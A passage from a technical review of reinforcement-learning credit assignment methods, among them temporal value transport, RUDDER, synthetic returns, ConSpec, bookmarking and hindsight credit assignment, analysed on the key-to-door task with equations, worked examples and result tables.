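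Hung and colleagues tested for harm of this kind on three DeepMind Lab tasks from an existing collection, which they chose because ordinary discounting should work well there:

- In a task where the agent collects mushrooms in a natural landscape, TVT did as well as the memory agent.
- In a maze where the agent returns repeatedly to the same goal, TVT's final score was modestly lower.
- In Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, where the agent has to remember which direction goes with each picture, TVT learned more slowly and finished lower than the memory agent, but still above the other two.

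The paper's main text mentions a lower score on only the visuomotor task, while the preprint's supplement reports lower scores on two tasks. In the visuomotor task, the agent should choose a direction by looking up the last time it saw the picture. TVT then rewards whatever the agent did that time, even if its answer was wrong.

These tests may understate the harm because the agents learned from 200-step segments, so TVT could send value back over 13 seconds at most. In the distractor tasks, it could send value back over the whole episode.

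### How much credit the key receives

Each read's weights sum to 1, so a single read cannot send back more than $\alpha$ times the predicted value. But the three read heads act independently, and their contributions add up. If all three put a weight of 0.8 on the key, the pickup gains 10.8 points for a prize of 5. One head can also trigger several splice events in the same episode. The algorithm does not keep the total equal to the reward the agent received.

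The distractor tasks hardly test whether the amount of credit is right, because taking the key carries no penalty and any clearly positive credit will teach the agent to take it. If taking the key carried a penalty of 4.5 points, the agent would still gain half a point overall by taking it. With one read head, the one-decision agent would value the key at 4.03 and leave it. With three heads, it would value the key at about 11.2 and take it even with a penalty of 8, losing 3 points overall. A task with a penalty in phase 1 would reveal both errors.

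TVT also has no rule for dividing a reward among several causes. If a door needed two keys, the read weights would depend on how closely each record matched the query, which may not reflect how much each pickup contributed. An irrelevant object that looked like a key could receive some of the weight. Hung and colleagues call TVT a heuristic and acknowledge that it biases the policy's objective when a task needs only short-term credit assignment. They hope later methods will avoid this bias.

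### What transport depends on

A splice event requires a useful memory to read, so TVT depends on how well the agent stores and searches its past, and on whether it has a reason to search. If the agent can see at the door that it is holding the key, it can predict the prize from its current observation and may never read its memory of picking up the key. TVT would then send no value back to the pickup, even though the key matters just as much, so giving the agent more information could make its credit assignment worse.

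In some later versions of the task, a TVT agent would not need to remember anything. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), for example, rebuilds key-to-door as a grid world with 15 steps to find the key, 90 among the apples and 15 at the door. The agent's observation always includes whether it has taken the key, which suits the paper's method of learning credit weights for pairs of steps.

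The early action and the later read must also fall in the same training segment, the stretch of experience from which the agent computes one update, because TVT cannot change rewards that the agent has already learned from. In the distractor tasks, Hung and colleagues used the whole episode as one segment. With the 200-step segments of the control tasks, the 450 steps of apple collecting would put the key and the door in different segments. Longer segments take more computer memory, which limits the delays TVT can handle. Raposo and colleagues avoid this restriction with a learned function that estimates a state's contribution to later reward without access to the later state.

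Transport never triggered on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the first reward follows a long, precise series of moves. It improved results on another Atari game, probably Bowling, which EFAVDB lists among the tasks Hung and colleagues used.

### A simpler successor

DeepMind has released the code for TVT. EFAVDB instead built a simplified method, temporal reward transport (TRT), and tested it on the MiniGrid version of key-to-door. In TRT, a separate network selects the steps that receive credit, so the agent needs no memory table. This network takes the episode as input and predicts whether the remaining rewards will exceed a threshold based on the best recent returns. Its attention layer, which works much like a read head, weights each step in that prediction.

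When a step's average weight is high enough, TRT adds later rewards to that step in proportion to the weight. It uses the undiscounted rewards the agent actually received and leaves out those from the first 100 steps. EFAVDB compared a standard policy gradient agent, A2C (advantage actor-critic), with and without TRT. As the distractor phase grew longer, A2C alone settled at about 5 points in phase 3, the reward for reaching the goal without the key. With TRT, the agent increasingly learned to take the key. TRT also helped when the gifts were worth more.

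Using actual rewards loses one of TVT's advantages. TVT sends back a prediction made at the door, which contains no apple reward, whereas TRT adds up all rewards after the first 100 steps. In EFAVDB's standard setting, the gifts are gone by step 80, so the 100-step gap happens to exclude them, and the credit TRT sent back to the key never included gift rewards in the tests of gift size and variance. In the DeepMind Lab game, where the apple phase lasts 450 steps, the same rule would send back most of the apple reward along with the prize.

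EFAVDB doubts that transporting actual rewards is worth the extra noise. It also expects problems when success requires a sequence of actions, because several steps may then predict the return equally well, and the attention weights cannot show which of them caused the return.

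## RUDDER: paying reward when the predicted return changes

Temporal value transport adds reward at the step where the agent picked up the key, so the total can exceed what the agent earned. RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards") replaces the environment's rewards instead. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a separate network to predict, at every step, the episode's total reward. Whenever the prediction changes, the agent receives the change as its reward. If taking the key raises the predicted total by 2.5 points, the agent gets 2.5 points at that step.

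### From a prediction to a reward

The predictor is an LSTM that reads the episode one step at a time. After step $t$ it outputs $\hat g_t$, its prediction of the return for the whole episode, including rewards the agent has already collected. With $\hat g_{-1} = 0$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

When these rewards are added up, every prediction except the last cancels:

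$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \tilde r_t = \hat g_0 + (\hat g_1 - \hat g_0) + \dots + (\hat g_T - \hat g_{T-1}) = \hat g_T$$

The last prediction, $\hat g_T$, may still differ from the actual return, $G_0$. RUDDER therefore adds the difference, $G_0 - \hat g_T$, either as one extra reward after the final step or spread evenly over all steps. The new rewards then sum to $G_0$.

*Contribution analysis* means working out how much each input contributed to a network's output. One way to do this is to take differences between predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divide the final prediction among the inputs. They prefer differences because the other two methods use later events to judge an earlier step, which makes the new rewards noisier.

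### Return equivalence and optimal redistribution

Two versions of a task are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. An optimal policy maximises this expected return, so return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. With the correction included, the task with RUDDER's rewards is return-equivalent to the original, however bad the predictor is.

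The theory assumes that episodes end and that the discount factor is 1. With discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step increases its weight, so the returns no longer match those of the original task. The theory also assumes that the task gives all its reward at the end. Key-to-door gives points for apples immediately, but an experimenter can withhold those points until the end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the state includes a running total of the points.

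Return equivalence does not guarantee faster learning, since even the original delayed reward is return-equivalent to itself. Learning becomes easiest when the redistribution is *optimal*, meaning that the expected sum of future new rewards is zero after every step. This happens exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $Q$ belongs to the version that gives all the reward at the end, so it includes points the agent has already collected. The agent can evaluate an action by averaging the new rewards it received for taking it. This average differs from the action's true value only by an amount that is the same for every action in that state, so the advantages are correct.

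These rewards depend on the previous step as well as the current one, which ordinary temporal-difference theory does not allow. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore work with a broader class of tasks, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward can also depend on earlier steps.

### The one-decision example

With a perfect predictor, the predicted return starts at 12.5. It rises to 15 if the agent takes the key and falls to 10 if it does not. Each step of the apple phase brings one sixth of a point on average, so a step that brings 1 point raises the prediction by five sixths, and a step that brings nothing lowers it by one sixth. The prediction does not change at the door because it already includes the prize.

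The table applies this to the two hard-case episodes from the first section.

| | Takes the key, $D = 6$ | Leaves the key, $D = 22$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the decision | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Reward for the key decision | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Rewards for the 60 apple steps together | −4 | +12 |
| Reward at the door | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 22 |

The full return gave both decisions credit of the wrong sign, whereas RUDDER gives each its true advantage. (If the network makes its first prediction only after the decision, that step receives 15 or 10, and the agent has to subtract a baseline of 12.5.)

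The agent benefits only if it uses the new rewards separately. If it sums them from the key decision onward, it gets back the original return with all the apple noise, and the hard case again needs 16 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The paper also allows a compromise that weights later rewards less, by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the apples contribute a variance of about 7 instead of 100, and the hard case needs little more than one episode. This weighting also helps if the prediction reacts a few steps late.

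With a perfect predictor, RUDDER would handle the penalty that caused errors in temporal value transport. If the penalty for taking the key is 4.5 points, RUDDER gives that action a credit of +0.25, and if the penalty is 8 points, the credit is −1.5. RUDDER also divides credit between causes. Suppose a 5-point door needs two keys and the agent takes each with probability 0.5. The expected prize is 1.25 at the start, 2.5 after the first key and 5 after the second, so the first pickup gets a credit of 1.25 and the second gets 2.5.

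### Learning to predict through the apples

Taking the key half the time contributes 6.25 to the variance of the return, and the apples contribute 9 in the easy case and 100 in the hard one. The key therefore explains 41% of the variance in the easy case and 6% in the hard case. Without information about the apples, a predictor would need about 36 episodes in the easy case to estimate the key's value with a standard error of 1 point, and about 400 in the hard case.

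But by the end of an episode the network has also seen the apples. If it counts them correctly, no randomness remains, because the return is $D + 5$ with the key and $D$ without it. Accounting for only 90% of the apple variance still cuts the 400 episodes to 40. Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the idea with a watchmaker deciding whether a brand is worth repairing. Bad weather raises delivery costs for every brand, but a watchmaker who can recognise its effect in past deliveries can exclude it and see what the brand itself costs.

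Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using an LSTM as a value function, which failed because returns vary too much at the start of an episode. RUDDER's predictor first learns to predict the return at the end of the episode, when little is still uncertain. To predict well there, it has to store the early event that mattered. The LSTM has no forget gate and its output is a linear function of what it has stored, so an event that adds 5 points to the final prediction also adds about 5 points as soon as the network stores it. The agent can then receive useful credit for the key while the early predictions are still inaccurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say they observed this on one of their toy tasks, but they did not publish those results.

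This advantage depends on the network's inputs. The Atari version of RUDDER gives the network pictures, actions and the approximate game time, but not the rewards. In Hung and colleagues' variable-value game at $r = 10$, if apples that give reward look the same as apples that don't, counting apples explains only 7% of the variance in total apple reward. The rest remains noise unless the experimenter also gives the network the past rewards.

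### If the predictor notices the key only at the door

Suppose the agent cannot see the key during the apple phase but can see it again at the door. The network can then make a perfect final prediction without storing whether the agent picked up the key. Its prediction stays at 12.5 through the key decision, changes with the apples, and jumps by +2.5 or −2.5 at the door. The redistributed rewards still sum to the return and the optimal policies are unchanged, but the key decision receives no credit, just as with the memoryless value function described earlier.

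Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem. They address it by giving the network the differences between successive states instead of the states, and they use a key and a door as an example. The indicator for holding the key changes only at the pickup and then stays on, so the network has to store that change to predict the prize.

Using differences as input would not solve the problem in EFAVDB's MiniGrid version, because the indicator changes again when the agent gets the key back for phase 3. On Atari, the network received the current frame as well as the differences, so it could rely on late clues there too. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" attributes the method's failure on the game Double Dunk to explaining away.

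The Atari network's training also encourages early predictions. Its main loss is the squared error of the last prediction, and a second loss, with a tenth of the weight, covers the predictions at every step. But knowing about the key barely improves these predictions until few apples remain, as with the value function discussed earlier.

### The replay buffer and the stopping rule

On Atari, RUDDER trains its predictor on a *lessons replay buffer* of up to 128 stretches of play. The buffer prioritises stretches with large prediction errors or returns far from the average, which preserves rare successes that the network would otherwise seldom train on.

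With a noisy distractor, however, an unusual return is mostly due to luck with the apples. As an extreme example, suppose the network predicts the return only from whether the agent took the key, and trains only on episodes with returns more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the hard case, it would estimate that the key is worth about 27 points instead of 5. A network that also counted the apples correctly would avoid this bias.

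The rule for ending a round of training is also too lenient for key-to-door. RUDDER scales the rewards so that the largest return so far equals 10, and it accepts a final prediction with an error below 2. If the best return in the DeepMind Lab room were 250 points, errors of up to 50 points, five times the value of the prize, would pass. A network that counted every apple and ignored the key would pass easily, and the agent would rely mainly on that network's redistributed rewards.

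The Atari version also splits play into stretches of 512 steps and cuts off the predictor's training signal every 128 steps. In the original key-to-door task, the apple phase alone lasts 450 steps, so the signal from an error at the door could not reach back to the key and train the network to remember it. A fair test on that task would need different settings.

### Toy tasks with delayed rewards

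Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with other methods on several small tasks, but only The Choice contains a reward unrelated to the decision being tested. The agent first chooses between two branches, then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. Each charged state it visits adds a fixed amount to the final reward on one branch and subtracts the same amount on the other. Another term cancels this effect on average, leaving only a bonus for choosing the better branch.

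The charged states play much the same role as random apples. However, the agent receives all its reward at the end, so it never has a separate rewarded activity to learn. The predictor can also see every charged state, so it can account for the noise. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 runs. (Its caption in the paper mentions the grid world, but the text assigns it to The Choice.)

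| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time was about the same at every delay, as expected if its network learned to account for the random part. When the delay grew 3.5-fold, learning time grew 4.6-fold for Monte Carlo and 5.8-fold for Q-learning. These figures do not support the paper's claim that RUDDER's advantage over traces is exponential in the delay, or its suggestion that the same holds for Monte Carlo.

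Trace-Back instead tests learning when the immediate reward is misleading. The agent loses 50 points if it moves up and then right, but receives 150 at the end. Any other first two moves earn 50 points immediately and nothing later. The moves after that are random and bring no reward. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes and Q-learning with traces needed about 187,000.

The best form of *reward shaping*, which adds guiding rewards but keeps the original ones, needed about 36,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo out of this comparison because it does not pass reward information back from later steps to earlier ones, but they note that it can solve the task very quickly. In the bomb task described earlier, small rewards also distract the agent from the larger delayed one, but they depend on the same movements that take it to the bomb or away from it.

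### Atari

The Atari experiments compare PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, with three runs per game and 200 million frames. RUDDER had the higher average score during training on 32 games and the higher final score on 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues identified Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest as the games where delayed reward matters most. The table shows final scores for these four games and for two where RUDDER did much worse.

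| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

In Bowling, RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, long before the game awarded points. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. The paper attributes RUDDER's trouble in Hero to spurious rewards, which appear when the prediction changes although nothing relevant has happened. None of these games varies an unrelated reward while keeping everything else fixed, so the scores are better evidence of how RUDDER handles delay than of how it handles distraction.

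### Later variants and comparisons

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later ways to divide a return. The simplest gives every step an equal share. This would not help with the apples, because dividing the return by the number of steps shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the hard case would still need 16 episodes.

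Randomised return decomposition learns a reward for each step by summing the rewards over a random subset of steps, scaling the sum up to the length of the episode, and fitting it to the return. The average fitting error includes a term for the variation between subsets, which is smallest when all steps have the same reward. The method therefore tends to even out the rewards, and a single decisive step such as the key pickup would lose part of its share of the reward. Larger subsets reduce this effect but take more computation.

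Another option is to predict each reward separately instead of the total, so that the prediction for the door's reward does not include the apples. SECRET, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe in their survey, trains an attention network to reconstruct the rewards of an episode and uses the network's attention to earlier steps as credit. Raposo and colleagues also predict rewards one at a time but assign credit differently.

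RUDDER is still used as a baseline. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tested it on a version of the watch-repair problem in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the decision (range 1,603 to 10,936). Selvakumar's own method, which tests statistically which parts of the state the agent's actions control, needed 1,532. When every RUDDER run is paired with every run of Selvakumar's method, RUDDER was faster in only 19 of the 400 pairs. The comparison favours Selvakumar's method, which was built for a small state with clearly separated parts, and Selvakumar also wrote the RUDDER implementation.

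*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* comes closest to testing RUDDER on key-to-door. RUDDER's released code could not be applied directly, so the paper builds the idea of redistributing reward into its own policy gradient agent. It reports that its learned weights outperformed several existing credit assignment methods on the task. But in its grid world, the agent's observation always shows whether it has the key. A predictor that reads whole observations could use this information only once the agent reaches the door, so the task tests how RUDDER handles both explaining away and the apples.

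## Learning which earlier states predict a later reward

RUDDER predicts the total reward of an episode, including the reward from apples. Raposo and colleagues predict the reward of each step separately, so the prediction for the door does not include the apples' reward. Their method, *synthetic returns*, learns how much each earlier state adds to a later reward. It then gives the agent that amount as extra reward whenever the agent enters that state.

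### The loss and the extra reward

The agent keeps a record of every state it has visited in the episode. From this record, a network computes a prediction $\hat r_t$ of the current reward, and training minimises the squared error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\hat r_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) \qquad \mathcal{L} = (r_t - \hat r_t)^2$$

Here $c(s_k)$ is the *contribution* of an earlier state, and $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward that the current state predicts by itself. The *gate* $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier contributions count at the current step. In key-to-door, the gate should be near 0 during the apple phase, when the picture shows whether an apple is within reach, and near 1 at the door.

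The agent learns from an augmented reward, with fixed weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$$

Computing $c$ requires only the agent's current state, so unlike temporal value transport, this method does not require the door to be within the stretch of experience the agent is learning from.

Raposo and colleagues started from a more general model with a separate contribution $c(s_k, s_t)$ for every pair of states. The agent would have to add these up at the end of each episode, which common software for training agents in parallel does not allow. So they split the function into $c$ and $g$, which assumes that each state matters to only one later state.

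### Why the apples drop out

In the one-decision example, the door gives 5 points with the key and 0 without it. With the gate fully open at the door, the best fit satisfies

$$b + c(\text{take}) = 5 \qquad b + c(\text{leave}) = 0$$

The two contributions differ by 5 in both the easy and the hard case, because the apple total $D$ appears in neither equation. The sum also includes the apple states, but they don't help predict the door's reward once the key is accounted for, so their best-fitting contributions are zero.

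These equations do not determine how to divide the reward between $b$ and $c$. The contributions could be 5 and 0 with $b = 0$, or +2.5 and −2.5 with $b = 2.5$. A separate network for $b$ is meant to encourage the second solution, in which the present state accounts for as much of the reward as possible. For one of their games, Raposo and colleagues enforced this by training $b$ on the reward alone and fitting the contributions to the remainder. In the example, this gives the second solution, whose contributions are the true advantages. If the agent takes the key only 10% of the time, the contributions are +4.5 and −0.5, which are again the true advantages.

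This works only if $b$ has no information about the key. If the agent can see at the door that it is holding the key, $b$ alone can predict the prize, and the pickup may get no contribution. In the key-to-door experiments, $b$ and $c$ used only an encoding of the current picture, while the policy used the agent's recurrent memory.

The apples still affect the policy because the augmented reward includes the ordinary reward. The table shows the hard case with $\beta = 1$ and contributions that differ by 5.

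| Discount factor | $\alpha$ | Worth of the key at the pickup | Standard deviation of the apple reward | Episodes for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0 | 0.43 | 4.4 | about 420 |
| 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 90 |
| 0.96 | 0.5 | 2.93 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.7 | 2 |

The agent can use a low discount factor to remove most of the noise from the apple rewards, because the extra reward arrives when it picks up the key. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal, and Raposo and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.5.

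### Experiments with synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues added their method to IMPALA, a policy gradient agent that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They trained the agent on a grid-world key-to-door task, four times with synthetic returns and four times without. Both versions learned to collect all the apples, but only the one with synthetic returns learned to fetch the key and open the door consistently. In three example episodes, the contribution spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed close to zero through the apple and door phases.

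The agent also learned to take the key in the version where opening the door only stops the penalties of phase 3. The contribution still spiked upward at the pickup, but it probably understated the key's value because the regression is fit only to rewards at steps that take place, not to the penalties the agent avoids. In the version with two keys and only losses at the door, the agent learned to take the yellow key, which led to the smallest loss.

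In the Chain task, the agent with synthetic returns learned to visit the trigger state, while the agent without them failed, as it had to because the last transition was blocked. The contribution was large at the trigger and close to zero at the other states. The agent has to pass through six of those states to reach the trigger, but the regression can distinguish them from the trigger because the agent sometimes turns back before reaching it.

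Delayed Catch requires dividing one final reward among up to 20 catches, which suits a model that adds up contributions. The agent with synthetic returns caught every ball after 60 million steps, while the ordinary agent averaged 13 out of 20 after 200 million. The ordinary agent did best with a discount factor of 0.99, while the agent with synthetic returns needed only 0.90. On Pong, which has no long delays, the two agents learned equally fast.

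The most difficult test was the Atari game Skiing, in which the player receives the penalties for all missed gates at the end. IMPALA failed without synthetic returns. Trained on synthetic returns alone ($\beta = 0$), it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of the earlier agent Agent57.

However, the reported curves are the best four of 40 runs, each with randomly chosen settings. Results varied a lot between runs, even within narrow ranges of settings. The comparison therefore shows how fast the method can learn Skiing, but a typical run might do much worse. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the method as stable only within a narrow range of settings.

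### The limits of the regression

Synthetic returns can credit several actions, as in Delayed Catch, where the contribution spiked at every catch. This contradicts Pignatelli and colleagues, who also write that the method assumes a single action deserves credit. However, the method does not add up the credit a state deserves for several later rewards. If a key opened a chest worth 2 points and a door worth 5, the gate could scale the same contribution to fit both rewards, but the agent would receive extra reward based on 5 points instead of 7. A key that opened the same door three times would also get credit for only one opening.

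Halving the gate $g$ and doubling $c$ leaves the prediction unchanged, so Raposo and colleagues cannot guarantee that $c$ settles on a meaningful scale, although the learned values looked sensible in their tests. When a state comes shortly before a reward, the agent may also count that reward twice, once through $c$ and once through ordinary learning. A low discount factor limits this double counting when the delay is long.

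When several earlier states predict the same reward, the regression does not determine which gets the credit. If every agent that takes the key also walks through a doorway, contributions of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2.5 each fit equally well. Raposo and colleagues suggest fitting the states in order, so that each accounts only for reward that earlier states left unexplained, but they did not test this. Doing so would settle the ambiguity by favouring the earliest predictor, which might not be the cause.

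### Contrasting successes with failures

In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for states that occur in successful episodes but not in failed ones, rather than predicting rewards. Their method, ConSpec, keeps up to 16 recent episodes of each kind and learns a small set of *prototypes*, usually eight. Each prototype is a vector that represents one critical step, such as picking up a key.

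At every step, ConSpec measures the similarity between the current observation's encoding and each prototype. Training pushes a prototype's highest similarity in each successful episode towards 1 and its highest similarity in each failed episode towards 0. A third loss term encourages different prototypes to match different moments.

The agent then receives extra reward when an observation matches a prototype. In the key tasks, a perfect match earned a fifth of the task's reward. This can change which policy is optimal, so Sun and colleagues also tested the reward

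$$\tilde r_t \propto \gamma\, \hat s_t - \hat s_{t-1}$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the similarity to a prototype. This version gives a bonus when the agent reaches a matching state and takes it back when the agent leaves, which provably preserves the optimal policy. It also worked in their key tasks.

These tasks are grid worlds with one to four keys, lasting 105, 205, 305 and 405 steps. The agent spends 85 steps in a waiting room after each key and earns 10 points for leaving through the final door. The waiting rooms are empty, so the tasks test long delays and multiple critical steps but not rewarded distractors.

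Sun and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. RUDDER, temporal value transport, synthetic returns and an exploration method all learned the one-key task, but their performance collapsed with more keys. ConSpec learned every version, and different prototypes came to match different keys. Its training time, excluding exploration, was about the same for two, three and four keys.

Sun and colleagues used a modified version of synthetic returns in their comparison. They left out $b$ because the image of the agent leaving through the final door already predicts the reward. They also changed the gate after the original failed to learn the multi-key tasks in the time allowed.

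Tasks with multiple keys are hard partly because one key is worth little to an agent that usually misses the others. In a second set of tasks, the agent could pick up each key independently but still needed all of them. If it picks up each of four keys 10% of the time, picking up any one of them raises the expected reward by only $10 \times 0.1^3 = 0.01$ points. ConSpec gives up to 2 points for a match, however likely the agent is to find the other keys. This exaggerates the key's present value but gives the agent a usable signal long before it can collect all four.

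ConSpec also learned a 3D task in which the agent has to choose a flat object, wait 40 steps, and then stand on it to pick an orange. One prototype came to match the pickup of any flat object, whether a box or a table. The agent could then solve the task with black objects, a colour it had not seen in training. With synthetic returns instead of ConSpec, the same base agent did not learn the original task.

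Apples would make it difficult to decide which episodes count as successes. In sparse tasks, Sun and colleagues count any rewarded episode, but in key-to-door the apples would make nearly every episode count. For games with frequent rewards, they select the highest-scoring episodes. In the hard case of the one-decision example, 71% of the top-scoring tenth of episodes include the key, compared with 48% of the rest. An unusually full apple room would separate the two groups far better, so the prototypes might match that instead of the key. Defining success by the door's reward avoids this problem, but the experimenter then has to specify which reward matters.

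### Marking decisions by a frequency test

Selvakumar's visual causal-chain bookmarking selects particular steps for credit and ignores the others. For a small, fully visible state, it counts how often each part of the state changes after each of two actions. If the rates are $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ over $n_0$ and $n_1$ steps, and $\hat p$ is the overall rate, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|\rho_0 - \rho_1|}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)}}$$

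A part counts as *controlled* if $z$ exceeds 4. Parts that change at the same rate under both actions count as noise. The method records situations where a controlled part has previously changed, then averages the episode's return separately for each action taken there. It pools episodes that differ only in noise.

In the watch-repair task, where only the first decision matters, the test begins after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. By then the "repaired" indicator has changed on roughly 20 of the 1,000 steps with the repair action and on no steps with other actions, which gives a $z$ of about 4.5. If only one action produces the change, $z$ is roughly the square root of the number of changes, so about 16 repairs, which give a $z$ of about 4, are enough. In all 20 runs, the method correctly identified which parts of the state the agent controlled.

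The task has no rewarded distractor, but two counters increase at random during the 50-step delay and reduce the final payment for a repaired watch. The published prices and costs imply that repairing gains 3.5 points on average for two of the four watch brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. The profit from a repair has a standard deviation of about 11, which is large compared with these averages.

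Fixed settings account for much of bookmarking's average of 1,532 episodes on this task. The method has to try each action at least 60 times for each brand, which takes 480 episodes. The agent passes when 95% of its last 750 decisions are correct, so most of those random choices have to drop out of the last 750 first. With these settings, a run needs at least about 1,150 episodes, and 19 of the 20 runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221.

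With apples, bookmarking would find the right decision, but its estimate of that decision's value would still be noisy because it averages the full return, including the rewards from apples. After 60 tries of each action in the hard case, the estimate of the key's 5-point benefit would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Collecting an apple also changes the state, so the method would bookmark many steps in the apple phase too.

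Selvakumar also tested a version for language models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps. This version replaces the frequency test with a rule that bookmarks every turn in which the agent changes the apps' data. It gives more credit to bookmarked turns whose output resembles the final observation.

At the last training step, 22 of 48 attempts succeeded (45.8%), compared with 17 of 48 (35.4%) for LOOP, which gives every turn in an episode the same credit. Each method had one training run, so the difference could easily be chance. AppWorld gives its reward at the end of each task and has no separately rewarded distractor.

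### When an irrelevant event accompanies success

Suppose the one-decision agent can step on a red tile after deciding whether to pick up the key. It steps on the tile in 90% of episodes where it has the key and 10% of episodes where it doesn't. The tile has no effect on anything, but the average door reward is 4 points higher in episodes where the agent steps on it.

Synthetic returns can handle this case because the regression includes both the tile and the key. The key predicts the door's reward exactly, so with enough episodes the tile's contribution falls to zero. If the agent always stepped on the tile when it had the key and never otherwise, the regression could not separate their contributions. If the network failed to recognise the key in the picture, the tile would get the full 4 points.

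ConSpec is more likely to reward the tile, because each prototype only has to distinguish successes from failures. If success means opening the door, one prototype can match the key perfectly. The loss discourages the other prototypes from matching the same moment, so another may match the tile, which separates the episodes almost as well. ConSpec also stops updating a prototype's examples once its average similarity is above 0.6 in successes and more than 0.6 higher than in failures. The tile's prototype could average 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures, so it might become fixed. With the simpler form of extra reward, the agent could then keep making detours to the tile.

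Bookmarking depends on whether the agent controls the event. If stepping on the tile changes its colour, the frequency test marks the colour as controlled, even though it has no effect on the reward. The method compares actions only between episodes in which the other controlled parts match, including whether the agent has the key. Among matching episodes, stepping on the tile makes no difference to the average return. This protection against false credit requires a small state that includes everything relevant. In the language-model version, an irrelevant change to an app's data can receive extra credit whenever the task succeeds.

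An event outside the agent's control can also predict success, like the lamp that temporal value transport wrongly credits. Suppose the lamp is lit in half of all episodes, and the door gives 10 points only in those episodes. An accurate synthetic return is +5 for seeing a lit lamp, −5 for seeing a dark one and 0 for not looking, so looking gains nothing on average. ConSpec's simpler reward gives a bonus for seeing the lit lamp but no penalty for seeing the dark one, so it encourages looking. Bookmarking would give the lamp no credit because the agent's actions do not change it.

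None of the three papers tests an irrelevant event that regularly accompanies success. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) includes a related test, the SkillLuck task, in which the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. The last action on the coin-flip branch should receive no credit even when the agent is rewarded, but of the methods compared, only the advantage and the paper's own method gave it zero.

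## Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Synthetic returns start from an early state and estimate what it adds to later rewards. Hindsight methods start from a later outcome and estimate what the agent probably did earlier. If the door has just opened, the agent must have taken the key. An agent can collect an apple with or without the key, so the apple's reward should not affect the credit for taking the key.

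*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) builds this reasoning into the advantage. A network learns the *hindsight distribution* $h$, the probability that the agent took an action given what happened afterwards. The method compares $h$ with the policy $\pi$, the probability of the same action before the outcome is known. If the two are equal, the outcome gives no information about whether the agent took that action. The outcome is a later state in one form of the method and the return in the other.

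### Conditioning on a later state

In the state form, $h(a \mid s_t, s_k)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s_t$, given that it later reached state $s_k$. The advantage is then

$$A(s_t,a) = r(s_t,a) - r_\pi(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}\left(\frac{h(a \mid s_t,s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s_t)} - 1\right) r_k\right]$$

Here $r(s_t,a)$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r_\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. Both are zero for the key decision. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $h/\pi$ is how many times more likely the later state becomes when the agent takes action $a$. A ratio of 1 gives the reward in that state a weight of zero.

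In the one-decision example, the agent takes the key half the time. Once the door has opened, the probability that it took the key is 1. The ratio is therefore 2, so taking the key receives a credit of $(2-1) \times 5 = 5$. Leaving the key has a ratio of 0, so it receives a credit of −5 from the same episode, even though the agent took the key. If the door stays shut, the reward is 0, so neither action receives credit. Half of the episodes end with an open door, so the credits average +2.5 and −2.5, which are the true advantages.

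The apple room looks the same whether or not the agent has the key, so the probability that the agent took the key, given an image of the room, is still 0.5. The ratio is therefore 1, and the apples receive no weight.

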